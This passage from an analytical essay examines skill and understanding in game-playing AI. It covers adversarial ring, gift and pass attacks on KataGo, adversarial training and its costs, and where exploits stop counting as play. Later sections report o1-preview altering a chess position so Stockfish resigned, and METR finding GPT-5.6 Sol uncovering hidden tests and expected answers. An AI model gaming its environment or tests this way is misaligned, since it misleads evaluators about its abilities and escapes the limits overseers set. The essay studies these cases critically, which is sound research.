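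People can also explain the gap easily in terms of living groups and capturing races. The post contrasts the real exploit with an imaginary attack in which the adversary makes reasonable-looking moves and KataGo gradually goes wrong, without any pattern that a human could point to. Since the real exploit is so easy to explain, the post's contrast suggests that living groups and capturing races are part of the game and not just a human way of seeing it.

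Still, human experts have blind spots too. Professionals generally regarded an early invasion at the 3-3 point, three lines in from both sides of a corner, as a mistake until programs began to play it. Now professionals play it regularly. People also have illusions that persist despite knowledge, such as seeing two equal lines as unequal after measuring them. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, Buckner (2019) uses the term "anthropofabulation" for scoring other minds against an inflated idea of human competence. A mistake that an ideal player would avoid is not enough to show that KataGo doesn't understand Go.

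But KataGo's error is more basic than the old opinion about the corner invasion. That opinion concerned a fine strategic judgement, while learners can tell by counting whether a group is about to run out of liberties. Human errors can also be easier to correct. Someone who sees two equal lines as unequal can measure them with a ruler and go by the result, and a player who feels that a ring is safe can count its liberties and overrule the feeling. KataGo has no separate procedure for checking its judgement. Its search could in principle do this, but the network that misjudges the ring also guides the search.

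### How efficiently a player learns

François Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, proposes to measure something other than skill. He argues that developers can buy almost any level of skill at a fixed task with enough built-in knowledge or training data. A high score at one game therefore says little about intelligence, which he defines as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In a much simplified form, a learner's score on a task depends on

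difficulty of generalising / (prior knowledge + experience)

Chollet rates a learner highly if it reaches a given level of skill in situations unlike those it has met, with little prior knowledge and little practice. He averages this rating over a range of tasks.

KataGo does poorly by this standard. Someone who played ten games of Go every day for 20 years would play 73,000, while KataGo's network learned from more than 56 million. If large rings appeared in even one game in 2,000, the network had about 28,000 games to learn about them from. A human professional will have seen very few large rings, but can work out how to handle them from the general idea of a liberty.

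The adversary needed far fewer games than KataGo did, but it was tested against the same opponent it had trained against, so it faced little that was new. It rarely beat programs it had not played. Its search could also use KataGo's network, which Chollet would count as knowledge it started with. Pelrine learned the attack from only a set of game records and could use it against several programs. But he also started with a great deal of knowledge from years of playing Go, so his score would be lower than these results suggest.

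Strictly, though, Chollet's measure applies to learners, and a frozen copy of KataGo no longer learns, so the measure rates the process that produced KataGo. Learning efficiency also doesn't define being good at Go, since a slow learner can become an excellent player and a quick learner may never study the game. Chollet's proposal is still relevant to the fourth view because a right answer is better evidence of understanding the less the position resembles the player's past experience.

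### Can we recognise understanding without counting wins?

The fourth view adds something to the others because understanding can be tested without playing a game. Wu took ring positions that KataGo misjudged and edited them to break the ring while keeping the inner group surrounded, and the misjudgement went away. Wang and colleagues compared the network's activity on a ring position with its activity on a position that differed by one stone. The activity was fairly similar up to layer 25 but clearly different in a few parts of layer 26. A version of the network that had trained on rings differed from the original in much the same places. These results suggest which parts of the network to study, though they don't show what it computes.

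These tests still need a standard for the right answer. The rules determine how many liberties a group has, but whether the group is alive depends on what would happen under best play. Players care about that because they lose points when their stones are captured. So the fourth view still relies on the idea of winning, though it doesn't require a record of wins against particular opponents.

A harder case for this view is a table that lists a best move for every possible Go position. It would never lose from a winning position, yet it would contain no concept of a liberty. If understanding requires such concepts, the fourth view implies that the table is bad at Go, which is very hard to accept. If the table does count as understanding Go, then understanding is just choosing correctly in every position, and the fourth view becomes a demanding version of the second, with positions in place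 of opponents.

The best reply is that no such table could exist, because Go has far too many positions to list. Any real player needs something more compact to handle positions it has never seen, and we can learn what that is from its mistakes. On this version of the view, understanding is whatever produces a player's good moves and would keep producing them in unfamiliar positions. Mayr and Vetter similarly argue in *Adaptive abilities* that accounts of ability focus too much on success and too little on how agents adapt as they act.

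This version leads to predictions that a rating does not. KataGo's average results alone would suggest that it should beat an amateur from a ring position as easily as from any other position in which it is equally far ahead. But if KataGo has the wrong concept of a liberty, it should fail in ring positions, recover when the ring is broken, and share the failure with other programs that learned in the same way. Wu's tests on other programs confirmed the last prediction.

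The two views also differ over what should happen after a program trains on rings. A program that has acquired the right concept should cope with rings of any shape, while one that has only learned the examples should lose when it meets a new shape. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* reports that a retrained KataGo still lost to a larger, oblong ring, and that people find such positions easy to handle.

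A defender of the second view can always add ring positions to the range of tests, and the average will then reflect the weakness. But a tester can't learn from the average that ring positions need adding, whereas a guess about the player's concepts could lead the tester to them. However, nobody seems to have made that guess before the adversary found the rings.

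## Can the weakness be trained away?

Early versions of KataGo misplayed Mi Yuting's Flying Dagger, a corner opening, until its developers added positions from that opening to the training games. If adding ring positions also fixed KataGo's weakness, its losses would look like a gap in its experience, but if the weakness kept returning in new forms, KataGo would seem to lack a concept. In early 2023, *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* left open whether KataGo almost had the right concepts, with one or two bugs, or had so many errors that a new adversary would always find another. Later experiments mostly favour the more pessimistic answer.

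### Why a ring might confuse a network

Wu's explanation starts with KataGo's convolutional network. Each layer computes a value for every point on the board from the previous layer's values at that point and its immediate neighbours, so information travels only one point per layer, which Wu compares to a game of telephone. KataGo also has components that summarise the whole board at once, as he explains in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, but such a summary doesn't necessarily show which stones form a group. The programs that copied AlphaZero's original design, which had no such components, also misjudge rings.

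A network limited in this way can still count liberties by passing running totals along a group. Suppose four stones, A, B, C and D, stand in a line and have 1, 0, 2 and 1 liberties of their own. The message from A to B is 1. The message from D to C is also 1, and adding C's own 2 liberties makes the message from C to B 3. At B, the network adds 1, 3 and B's own 0 to get the correct total of 4. The method also works for groups that branch without forming loops, because no message comes back to where it started.

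In a ring, the messages keep circulating and count the same liberties again. In a ring of 20 stones with 5 liberties, the messages travelling in each direction have counted all 5 after 20 layers, so the total at any stone is at least 10. After 40 layers it is at least 20, and a group close to capture looks very safe. Large rings in danger are too rare for training to correct this error. Small rings, such as the stones around a one-point eye, are very common, and a few layers can cover the whole shape.

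The 2023 post's writer doubted that Wu's explanation was complete, because KataGo can solve simpler problems involving liberties inside a group. Wu replied that this supported his explanation, since KataGo failed only when there was a large ring. It made the same mistake whether most of the ring's liberties were outside it or shared with the group inside. Wu was more than 70% confident that convolution and the shortage of examples were the main reasons, even if he had the details wrong, but said he had no direct confirmation that KataGo counts in this way.

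Wang and colleagues compared network activity and found differences in layer 26. These suggest that a fairly small part of the network determines whether it treats the ring as safe, but not that this part counts liberties, let alone that it counts them twice.

In the interview with Go Magic, Wu is more cautious and says that nobody is entirely sure why networks make this mistake. He mentions another rule of thumb that fails for loops. If the opponent controls at least two of the four points diagonal to an eye, the eye is usually false and doesn't help keep the group alive. But a group that loops back on itself can live with two eyes that both look false, a shape called the two-headed dragon. People also find this confusing at first, but usually understand it soon after someone explains it. On this broader account, KataGo has learned several rules that work for ordinary groups and wrongly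 applies them to loops.

### KataGo's training on rings

Since December 2022, KataGo's developers have started some of its self-play games from positions with rings. At first these games were 0.08% of the total, and all of them started from hand-written positions. The share grew to a few tenths of a percent as online players found other kinds of ring. After several hundred million more training steps, the original adversary's win rate had dropped sharply, and it eventually reached zero.

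But the adversary could also train further. In 2023 Wang and colleagues retrained it against a KataGo network with five months of ring training, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tom Tseng and colleagues first attacked KataGo's strongest network from December 2023, which they estimate needs only 64 visits to play better than any human. Their new cyclic adversary won 65% of games against it at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. The adversary nearly always built the same shape inside the ring, so the team suspects that KataGo's training had left fewer variants that worked.

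In February 2024 KataGo's developer added positions from this attack to the training games. By May the adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%. The team then trained another adversary, which made a larger, oblong ring and beat the May 2024 network in 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. They started from the 2023 adversary and needed 293 more processor-days, less than 1% of the compute used to train the KataGo network. The win rate was still rising when they stopped training.

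The larger ring also worked against the December network. At 65,536 visits, the new adversary beat that network in 35% of games, more often than the adversary that had trained against it did. So the weakness predated KataGo's latest training, and the earlier attack had missed it.

Pelrine learned both attacks from the game records. *Positional adversarial training*, a page on the project's website, describes his games against the December network. He needed more than 20 attempts to win with the earlier attack at 512 visits, but won with the larger ring on his third attempt, at 4,096 visits. The earlier attack worked only after he found a final threat that would also capture valuable stones elsewhere, which made it a natural move even for a player who wasn't trying to capture the ring.

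### A weakness without rings

Tseng's team also looked for weaknesses that did not involve rings. They started from an early version of the original adversary, before it had learned the cyclic attack, and trained it against the December 2023 network. The resulting adversary won 91% of games at 512 visits, using what the team call the gift attack.

In this attack, KataGo plays a stone that lets the adversary capture two stones. KataGo then needs to capture one back, but the rules forbid this because it would repeat an earlier board position. The adversary arranges the stones so that capturing the two saves one of its dead groups.

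In one game on the *Positional adversarial training* page, KataGo's estimate of its winning chances reaches 98% by move 24. From move 206 it repeatedly offers two stones, which is harmless at first. At move 263 the adversary makes an eye at the top of the board, so another such offer there would save the adversary's group. KataGo makes one at move 344. It still seems to be winning, but at move 366 it makes the same mistake on the left side and loses by 10.5 points.

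This error is strange because KataGo trained under the rule against repetition, and its network receives a list of the moves that the rule forbids. Offering the stones would gain KataGo nothing even without the rule, and a human player could avoid the trap by not offering them.

The gift attack is less dangerous than the cyclic one because the loss comes only a few moves after the mistake, so a longer search usually finds it. The adversary's win rate drops sharply above about 1,000 visits. Pelrine made the attack work at one visit but failed at 256 and 512. KataGo's developer also added gift positions to the training, and the adversary then lost all 200 test games against the May 2024 network at 512 visits.

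Still, miscounting liberties around a ring cannot explain the gifts, so even fixing that miscounting completely would have left KataGo with a mistake that a person would easily avoid.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Tseng's team also tried a defence without hand-written positions. They began with the original KataGo network and the original adversary. In each round, the network played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, until its results against the adversary stopped improving. The adversary then trained against the improved network. After nine rounds, the team trained a final adversary to attack the defended network.

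A reader of the 2023 post had predicted that such a contest might cycle forever. If a network could not recognise rings in general, it might learn to avoid them in the top left corner and forget this when the adversary moved to the top right. The adversary could then return to the top left.

With at least 16 visits, each hardened network usually beat all the earlier adversaries as well as the one it had just trained against, so it was accumulating defences rather than forgetting old ones as it learned new ones. One likely reason is that its training data still included games from every earlier round.

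But these defences did not combine into a general one. The final adversary won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536, although it had trained only against searches of up to 512 visits. Every adversary in the series used rings, but the ring enclosed a very large group in the second round and a small diamond in the last. Each variation seems to have been partly a new problem for the network, though the differences hardly matter to a person, who can usually save the ring by capturing the group inside it first.

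The hardened networks also kept losing when limited to very few search visits per move, even to the adversary they had just trained against. Much of their improvement therefore depended on search, and their evaluations of rings without search were still unreliable.

The final adversary had followed the network through all nine rounds, an advantage an outside attacker would not have, so the team trained a new adversary that had seen none of the intermediate networks. It still learned a cyclic attack, using less than 5% of the compute used to train the hardened network. It won 81% of games when the network searched with 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096 visits. Another new adversary won 91% at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096. The defence helped when the network had time to search, though the team warn that an adversary can make little progress for a long time and then suddenly improve.

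The rarity of rings may explain why KataGo first learned the wrong rule, but it is a poor explanation for mistakes that remain when nearly a fifth of the training games are against an opponent that builds rings. However, the nine rounds of defence took only 282 processor-days, compared with the team's estimate of 21,681 for the original network, and longer training might have taught a more general rule.

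### A different kind of network

Every program known to have the weakness seemed to use a convolutional network. *Vision transformer*, another page on the project's website, gives this as the reason for testing a different design. A vision transformer divides the board into squares, in this case two points by two, and each layer can combine information from distant squares, so it doesn't have to pass a liberty count from one neighbour to the next.

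Tseng's team trained a transformer from scratch through self-play. The team rates it just below the highest human rating on record when it uses 32,768 visits. A version with 65,536 visits reached ninth place on KGS and won two of three games against professionals. It misplayed the Flying Dagger in the game it lost, because the team lacked the extra positions that had corrected this weakness in KataGo.

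The transformer was also vulnerable to the cyclic attack. After the team retrained the original adversary against it, the adversary won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. The retraining alone took 409 processor-days, a large amount compared with the 563 used to train the transformer. But Pelrine also beat the transformer at 65,536 visits, and found this the easiest of the newer attacks to carry out.

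The result rules out convolution as the only cause of the weakness, because a network that doesn't depend on passing messages between neighbours makes the same mistake. This does not contradict Wu, who said in 2023 that a transformer might or might not do better.

The team also built a ring position on an 11×11 board, where information has a shorter distance to travel. Black was winning, but at 512 visits the transformer gave White a 79.9% chance of victory. When the team swapped one stone to break the ring, the transformer's estimate for White fell to 1.7%.

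The other half of Wu's explanation is still plausible. A rule that ignores loops may be easier to learn than the correct one, and self-play rarely penalizes it. A transformer could learn the same rule in a different way. Tseng's team also suspect self-play, because an opponent that reasons in the same way is unlikely to expose a shared mistake. With more self-play, the transformer got stronger but also more vulnerable to the original adversary. The team don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would avoid the problem.

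ResTNet, a 2024 design, alternates convolutional and transformer blocks. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* reports that ResTNet plays better than a convolutional network of similar size and handles a set of ring positions better, but is still vulnerable.

The table shows the main results. The last column gives the compute used to train the adversary, including any earlier adversary it started from, as a percentage of the compute used to train its target. Tseng's team estimated KataGo's training compute to be higher than Wang and colleagues did, so the original attack is listed at 10% instead of 14%.

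| Network under attack | Attack | Visits | Adversary's wins | Relative compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022 | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
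| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Hardened over nine rounds | Final adversary | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Hardened over nine rounds | Final adversary | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Hardened over nine rounds | New adversary | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

### What a defence costs

Defending against any attack that stays the same takes little computing time. Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 5,114 processor-days, about 18 times as many as training the defences. Attackers still have the advantage, because they need to find only one variant that the defence doesn't stop. Tseng's team think that training a Go program against a large enough collection of attacks might protect it completely, but this would first require a much faster way to produce the attacks.

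Hardening the network also made it weaker in ordinary play. It lost 66% of its games against the original KataGo network when both used 4,096 visits. The team estimate that its rating fell by 107 points, which still leaves it 1,140 points above the highest human rating on record.

Some of this loss may be due to how the team trained the network. To keep the experiment simple, they used only one set of rules and turned off several features of KataGo's normal self-play. KataGo's own training uses far fewer ring positions and didn't obviously weaken it, since its May 2024 network is slightly stronger than the one from December. Strength and safety also don't conflict in principle, because perfect play would provide both.

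Which network is more skilled still depends on whether skill means strength against a range of opponents or being hard for anyone to beat. The original network should get better results against strong programs that play ordinary Go, but the hardened one is probably harder to exploit when both have time to search. At 4,096 visits, the original loses 97% of its games to its adversary, while the hardened network loses 59% to an adversary that took more than three times as much compute.

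Even this comparison depends on thinking time. At 256 visits, the new adversary learned to beat the hardened network sooner than the original adversary had learned to beat the original network.

An average over opponents does not always favour the original network either. If every opponent were as strong as the best human on record, the Elo formula predicts that the original would lose about 0.08% of its games and the hardened network about 0.14%. Predictions across such large rating gaps are rough, but by these figures the hardened network would have the better average if more than about one opponent in 1,500 used the original cyclic attack. The original is therefore the better choice for analysing ordinary games, and the hardened network for a sponsor who offers a prize for beating a program.

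### Where the contest stands

Wu told Go Magic that KataGo now evaluates the vast majority of its former problem positions correctly because of the added examples, but he considers the underlying problem unsolved. Capturing races differ in how many liberties each group has, which liberties are shared, how large the eyes are and how many groups are involved. Nobody can list every combination, and he expects the network to still misevaluate some large ring with the right mixture of features. He says people often understand the idea after a few examples.

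The published win rates do not cover KataGo's newest networks. In May 2024 its developers began releasing networks with a larger design, which Tseng's team did not test because their software would have needed changes. KataGo is still improving, according to the release notes for version 1.16.5, and in 2026 it added support for transformers. Neither development is a good reason to think the weakness has gone, because greater strength in ordinary play did not remove it from earlier networks, and the 2024 transformer had it too. Someone would have to train an adversary against the newest networks to find out how often they would lose.

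## Which exploits count as playing the game?

In both the ring and gift attacks, KataGo misjudges the board and the adversary punishes the mistake with legal moves, so the adversary is at least playing Go, however bad its other moves are. Other exploits depend on a technicality in the rules or a fault in the software that runs the contest and records the result. Wins that depend on these are weaker evidence of skill at the game.

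As a rough test, an exploit counts as playing the game if the loser could have prevented the loss by playing better. KataGo could have saved its rings with simple moves, so those defeats count. Playing better chess can't stop an opponent who can alter the computer's record of the game, so a win of that kind doesn't count. The pass attack is harder to classify, and people argued about it as soon as the researchers announced it in 2022.

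### Winning by passing

Many Go programs use John Tromp and Bill Taylor's rules, which Tromp lists on his page *The game of Go*. Under their version of area scoring, an empty point counts for a player only if it "reaches" that player's colour and not the other. A point reaches a colour if a path of neighbouring empty points leads from it to a stone of that colour, so a single stray black stone inside a large white area can stop all the empty points around it from counting for White.

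The adversary uses this rule by walling off one corner and scattering weak stones across the rest of the board, which it leaves to KataGo. *Pass attack*, a page on the project's website, notes that KataGo could easily capture most of these stones. Instead KataGo passes, since it seems to be far ahead, and the game ends when the adversary passes too.

An invented example shows how much the scoring matters. Suppose each side has 80 stones on the board. The adversary, playing Black, has used 30 of its stones to enclose 30 empty points in a corner and scattered the other 50. The remaining 171 empty points all reach both colours. White gets 6.5 points of komi.

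| Scoring | Adversary | KataGo |
|---|---|---|
| Tromp-Taylor, board as it stands | 80 + 30 = 110 | 80 + 6.5 = 86.5 |
| After removing the 50 stray stones | 30 + 30 = 60 | 80 + 50 + 171 + 6.5 = 307.5 |

The players take turns, so they have placed about the same number of stones. Under the first method, a small corner with no enemy stones in it is therefore enough to win.

Two people would use the second method. Under the American Go Association's rules, for example, players who have both passed should try to agree on the status of every group. If they disagreed about the stray stones, they would normally play on, and White would capture those stones.

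The adversary won all but one of its 1,048 games against KataGo without search, a win rate of 99.9%. Wang and colleagues examined another 250 games more closely. KataGo passed and lost in 247 and won the three in which it did not pass. KataGo's predicted winning margin after its last move averaged 134.5 points, but the adversary's next pass ended the game with KataGo losing by about 86. When the team barred KataGo from passing early, the same adversary lost all 1,000 of its games, which confirms that it had been winning through the pass.

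A little search also stops the attack. At eight visits per move, KataGo still lost 88% of games to a version of the adversary that exactly simulated KataGo's search. At 16 visits it lost 8%, and from 32 visits the adversary could no longer exploit it. A program that searches even one move past its own pass can detect that the opponent's pass would end the game.

### Was KataGo playing a different game?

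In a 2022 forum discussion titled *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, one reader objected that KataGo plays by the rules people use and would have won under them. The reader said its developers had built it for human players, who would find it annoying if it insisted on capturing hopeless stones. In the reader's view, KataGo had therefore done what its users wanted, and the researchers had beaten it on a technicality those users don't care about. The reader later added that the situation was less clear-cut than it had first seemed.

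One of the researchers replied that KataGo's training had included the rules the adversary trained under. KataGo's network receives the rules as part of its input, so it can adapt its play to them. When KataGo scores a game, it ignores some dead stones, but only those that could not survive even if their owner made any number of moves in a row. The stray stones in the published games did not meet that condition. According to the researcher, no version of area scoring that KataGo has supported would have given KataGo the win.

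Wang and colleagues add that KataGo's training used no set of rules more often than the one in their matches. KataGo has optional settings that make it pass more like a person, but the team had turned them off.

These replies answer the charge that the researchers changed the game. If someone had declared that five stones in a row wins and beaten KataGo that way, the result would have shown nothing about Go. But KataGo had already played many games under the rules used in these matches.

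The critics still have a point about why KataGo makes this mistake. It trained on many rule sets, and Wu estimated that only a few percent of its games used these exact rules, or perhaps 10 to 20% counting rules that differ in ways irrelevant to the attack. Under KataGo's published rules for territory scoring, a different way of counting, two passes lead to extra phases in which the players can capture dead stones without losing points. An early pass is therefore harmless in some of KataGo's training games but loses the game in others. KataGo may have carried over a habit of passing early from the games where it was harmless, though nobody has tested this. Wang and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation, that the adversary's games look very unlike KataGo's games against itself.

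A neural network could have avoided this mistake. Late in the game, the adversary's much smaller network predicted the final score to within about two points, while KataGo's prediction was typically off by more than 200.

Another participant in the discussion accepted that the weakness was real but doubted that it was worth fixing. The participant imagined a road strewn with lifelike models of children, where one figure in a thousand is a real child. A tired driver relying on instinct would eventually hit a real child, while an alert driver would notice and check. Instructors could train all drivers for such a road, but that would take time away from teaching them about more likely dangers. KataGo's network is like the driver's instinct, in that it suggests moves for the search to check and people don't normally rely on it alone.

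The pass attack counts as playing the game if the test is whether better play could have prevented the loss. KataGo only had to capture a few stones before passing, and with 32 visits it avoided the trap. But the win shows only a very small skill that KataGo's network lacks, which is judging when it is safe to pass. A person who lost their first computer game this way could avoid repeating the loss after one sentence of explanation.

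### Interfering with a chess program

In early 2025, Alexander Bondarenko, Denis Volk, Dmitrii Volkov and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research asked seven language models to beat the chess engine Stockfish. Time described the task as seemingly impossible, since Stockfish is far stronger than any human or any of the models. The models could write out their reasoning before each move. According to Fortune (2025), they entered their moves through a command line, which also let them do other things on the computer.

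The researchers ran hundreds of trials with each model and looked for attempts to win by means other than choosing moves. OpenAI's o1-preview made such attempts in 37% of trials and DeepSeek's R1 in 11%. Only o1-preview succeeded, in 6% of trials. In one trial, it was losing and altered the computer's record of the position until its opponent resigned. It had first noted that the task was to win against a powerful engine, not necessarily to win fairly. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet made such attempts only after the researchers dropped hints, while the newer models o1 and o3-mini never did.

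These percentages are rough. Ladish told Time that developers change their models without announcing it, so the same test might give different results later. o1-preview had interfered more often in preliminary trials, but the rate then dropped, and the researchers left those trials out. Volkov thinks the study underestimates R1's success because heavy demand on DeepSeek's service reduced the model's reasoning time.

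Critics objected mainly to the word "cheating". In *A Pair of AI Models Purportedly Acquired Consciousness and Cheated at Chess*, López quotes the biologist Carl Bergstrom, who thinks it anthropomorphises a model to accuse it of cheating when it uses the means available to complete a task. On this account, the more likely explanation is that nobody had properly told the models to keep to legal chess moves. The result would be more worrying if they had ignored such an instruction.

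This objection has some force as a defence of the models. Someone who edits a saved game at home to see what happens isn't cheating anyone, but doing the same in a tournament would be a scandal. Telling a model to win and giving it free access to the computer doesn't make clear which situation it is in. But whether or not o1-preview did anything wrong, its wins don't show that it plays chess well, because it didn't win by finding good moves.

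A rating based only on results would not show this. If o1-preview wins 6% of its games against Stockfish and loses the rest, the Elo formula puts it about 480 points below one of the strongest engines in the world. Language models that have to choose legal moves play far below that level. In July 2026, ChessBench (2026), a test of language models at chess, rated the best of them at 1149, roughly the strength of a novice or casual player. A player with that rating would expect to score one point in about 18,000 games against an opponent rated 2850, the top of ChessBench's range for grandmasters.

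ChessBench also records how often models attempt illegal moves, and treats these as signs that a model has lost track of the board. Such a move is a failure at chess. When o1-preview altered the position, it understood that it was losing, and the change was useful. Both break the rules, but only the illegal moves reveal much about how well a model can follow a game.

### When cheating changes the score

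In chess, the tester at least has a clear idea of what the model should be doing. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, met the same difficulty in programming tests, where cheating was so common that it changed the main result by a factor of more than twenty.

METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the tests include over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

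METR counts a run as cheating if the model improves its score by exploiting a fault in the test environment or using a method the task forbids. In some runs, GPT-5.6 Sol found ways to uncover the hidden tests or the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often with GPT-5.6 Sol than with any other public model it had tested in the same setup. Its estimate of the model's time horizon depends on how it treats the runs with cheating.

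| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR doesn't consider any of these measurements robust. The last figure is far outside the range in which METR's tasks give reliable results. The second interval is so wide because discarding the cheating runs leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. Based on other test results and the general trend, METR thinks the model is not far ahead of its rivals. Some of those results came from OpenAI, which also had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

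More data would narrow the intervals, but METR would still have to choose which row to use. Suppose a model attempts an eight-hour task ten times. It solves the task honestly three times, fails honestly three times, and cheats four times. The same ten runs give different results depending on how the tester scores cheating. If cheating counts as failure, the success rate is 30% and the task is beyond the model's time horizon. If the tester discards the cheating runs, the rate is 50% and the task is exactly at the horizon. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70% and the task is within the horizon.

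Each method fits a different description of the task. A run that gets round the stated limits has failed if the task is to write a working program within them, but has succeeded if the task is to get the scorer to accept the answer by any means. Under the first description, the run is like a chess game in which one player moves the pieces while the opponent is away, which doesn't count as a win. Discarding such runs suits a tester who wants to know how well the model performs within the limits, but it assumes that the remaining runs are a fair sample. They may not be, because a model might cheat mainly on the tasks that are hardest for it.

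None of the three methods shows how often the model would have succeeded if cheating had been impossible. In the example, the four cheating runs might all have succeeded honestly or all have failed, so the honest success rate could be anything from 30% to 70%. METR's usual method gives the lower end of this range, as long as METR has caught all the cheating.

Even if cheating counts as an ability, the highest figure, 270 hours, is not a reliable measure of how much work the model can do. METR measures a task by how long a person takes to do it properly, but finding the expected answer in a badly protected file might take ten minutes whether the proper solution takes an hour or a month. The runs do show that the model is good at finding faults in tests, which matters to anyone who has to keep it within limits, but measuring that skill would require a different scale.

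### Where to draw the line

The simplest proposal is to count an exploit as playing the game if the written rules allow it. Taylor defends something like this in *The game of Go*. He regards the ten core rules as the "real" ones because they contain everything a computer or a game theorist needs to know, while the other rules deal with the convenience and impatience of live players. On this view, the pass attack is good Go under Tromp-Taylor rules, but altering the record of a chess position isn't chess, because no rule of chess permits it as a move.

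A win can be legal and still be poor evidence of the winner's skill. Fortune reports that some models in the chess experiment used Stockfish itself to choose their moves. The moves may then all be legal and the play excellent, but the skill is the engine's. Taylor would place this under what a colleague of his called "rules about playing the game", which cover things like clocks and unfair advice. Those rules are about the contest and the people in it, so we can't determine from the core rules alone whose skill a win displays.

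The patch against the pass attack can make KataGo lose a game it would otherwise win. In one position that Wang and colleagues describe, whoever plays first in a certain corner loses stones there. The ordinary KataGo passes and wins by 8.5 points, while the patched one has to play in the corner and loses by 25.5. The opponent makes only legal moves, but its win owes more to the researchers' code, which bars KataGo from a pass that the rules of Go allow, than to KataGo's judgement.

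Written rules can also differ from the rules in force. According to the notes to KataGo's rules, the written Chinese rules appear to forbid any move that recreates an earlier board position, but many tournaments don't apply this rule. A player who relied on it at such a tournament would be mistaken about the rules of the game being played.

The designer's intention seems to be a better guide in METR's case. Its tasks are recent and have a known purpose, and nobody who sets a programming problem wants the solver to look up the answer. But intention is less helpful with older games. Go has no known designer, and *Street Fighter Alpha 2* players built an entire style of play on a bug.

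Even when a game's designers are known, they may have had two different intentions. Tromp and Taylor allow an amendment to their rules that they describe as a practical shortcut. After two passes, the players can end the game by agreeing on which stones to remove. If they don't agree, the game ends as it stands only after four passes in a row. Under the core rules, the adversary wins at once. Under the amendment, KataGo would have had another turn to start capturing the stray stones. The 2022 critics appealed instead to the intentions of KataGo's developers, but the intentions of a player's trainer don't determine what the game is.

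The chess experiment is similarly ambiguous. Its designers wanted to see whether models would interfere with the environment, so they had prepared for interference as a legitimate outcome of the test, though it is not a legitimate way to win at chess.

A third proposal is that what counts as playing the game depends on what players generally accept. This explains why people remove dead stones without capturing them, and why editing a saved game is harmless at home but fraud in a tournament. Its weakness is that different groups of players may accept different things. Notes on Go programming from the University of Alberta distinguish people, who settle dead groups by agreement, from programs, which often use rules based on Tromp-Taylor. KataGo and the adversary are both programs, so the adversary won by the practice of computer Go, though it lost badly by the practice of the people who use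 KataGo every day.

Practices can also be bad guides to skill. Sirlin's scrubs may all agree that repeated throws are unfair, but that doesn't make them better at the game than the player who throws them. Taylor complains that some promising beginners give up Go because they find the free removal of stones puzzling and unfair, although experienced players take it for granted. When a task is new, as when someone asks a language model to beat a chess engine from a command line, there may be no established practice to appeal to.

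Testers can avoid much of this trouble by stating beforehand what will count. If the Palisade researchers had told every model to win only by legal chess moves, nobody could have blamed the wording for what o1-preview did. METR also thinks a task's wording can affect how often models cheat. But testers can't list every fault in the software in advance, because they usually haven't noticed the ones they leave out. So METR's definition refers to "expected" limits, and somebody still has to read the runs and decide whether the model kept within them.

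## Attempts to define "good at the game" formally

Somebody has to read METR's test runs to decide which of them count as cheating. A formal definition of skill would remove the need for that kind of judgement, because anyone with enough results could calculate whether a player is good at Go and whether a particular win was an exploit. The teams that attacked KataGo proposed several such definitions, and six players make useful test cases for them:

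- the cyclic adversary
- KataGo, meaning the June 2022 network that the adversary trained against
- a KataGo trained for longer, here the network from December 2023, which took about 54% more computation
- a strong amateur who has learned the exploit, such as Pelrine
- a novice who follows a written recipe for the exploit
- the hybrid, an imaginary program that plays like the adversary against KataGo and like KataGo against everyone else

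Nobody has built the hybrid, but it would take little work. The adversary already queries KataGo's network during its games, so the hybrid could run KataGo and play its moves against any other opponent. This assumes that the hybrid always knows who its opponent is.

### Looking for a cycle

Wang and colleagues looked for non-transitivity as a sign that their adversary was exploiting KataGo and not just playing better Go. Stated as a rule, an adversary A's win over a victim V counts as exploitation if some baseline player B loses to V but beats A. If A had beaten V by playing better Go, it should also beat players weaker than V.

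The rule gives sensible results in three of the six cases. For the adversary, the baseline can be the novice who beat it. For Pelrine, it can be a professional, who loses to KataGo but beats a 6-dan amateur. For a novice who wins with the recipe, it can be almost any club player.

The rule fails for the hybrid. It would count the hybrid's wins over KataGo as exploitation only if some baseline lost to KataGo and beat the hybrid. No such baseline can exist, because the hybrid would play it exactly as KataGo does. The hybrid's wins therefore don't count as exploitation, although they are the same games that the adversary wins. Limiting the winner's training wouldn't help either, since the hybrid needs no training beyond the adversary's.

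It is reasonable to count the hybrid as a good player, because it is as strong as KataGo against everyone else. But the rule is wrong about how the hybrid beat KataGo, because it infers this from the winner's other games. That works only if the winner plays in much the same way against everybody, and people often don't. Pelrine plays ordinary Go against other people and uses the rings only against programs, so he is a weaker version of the hybrid.

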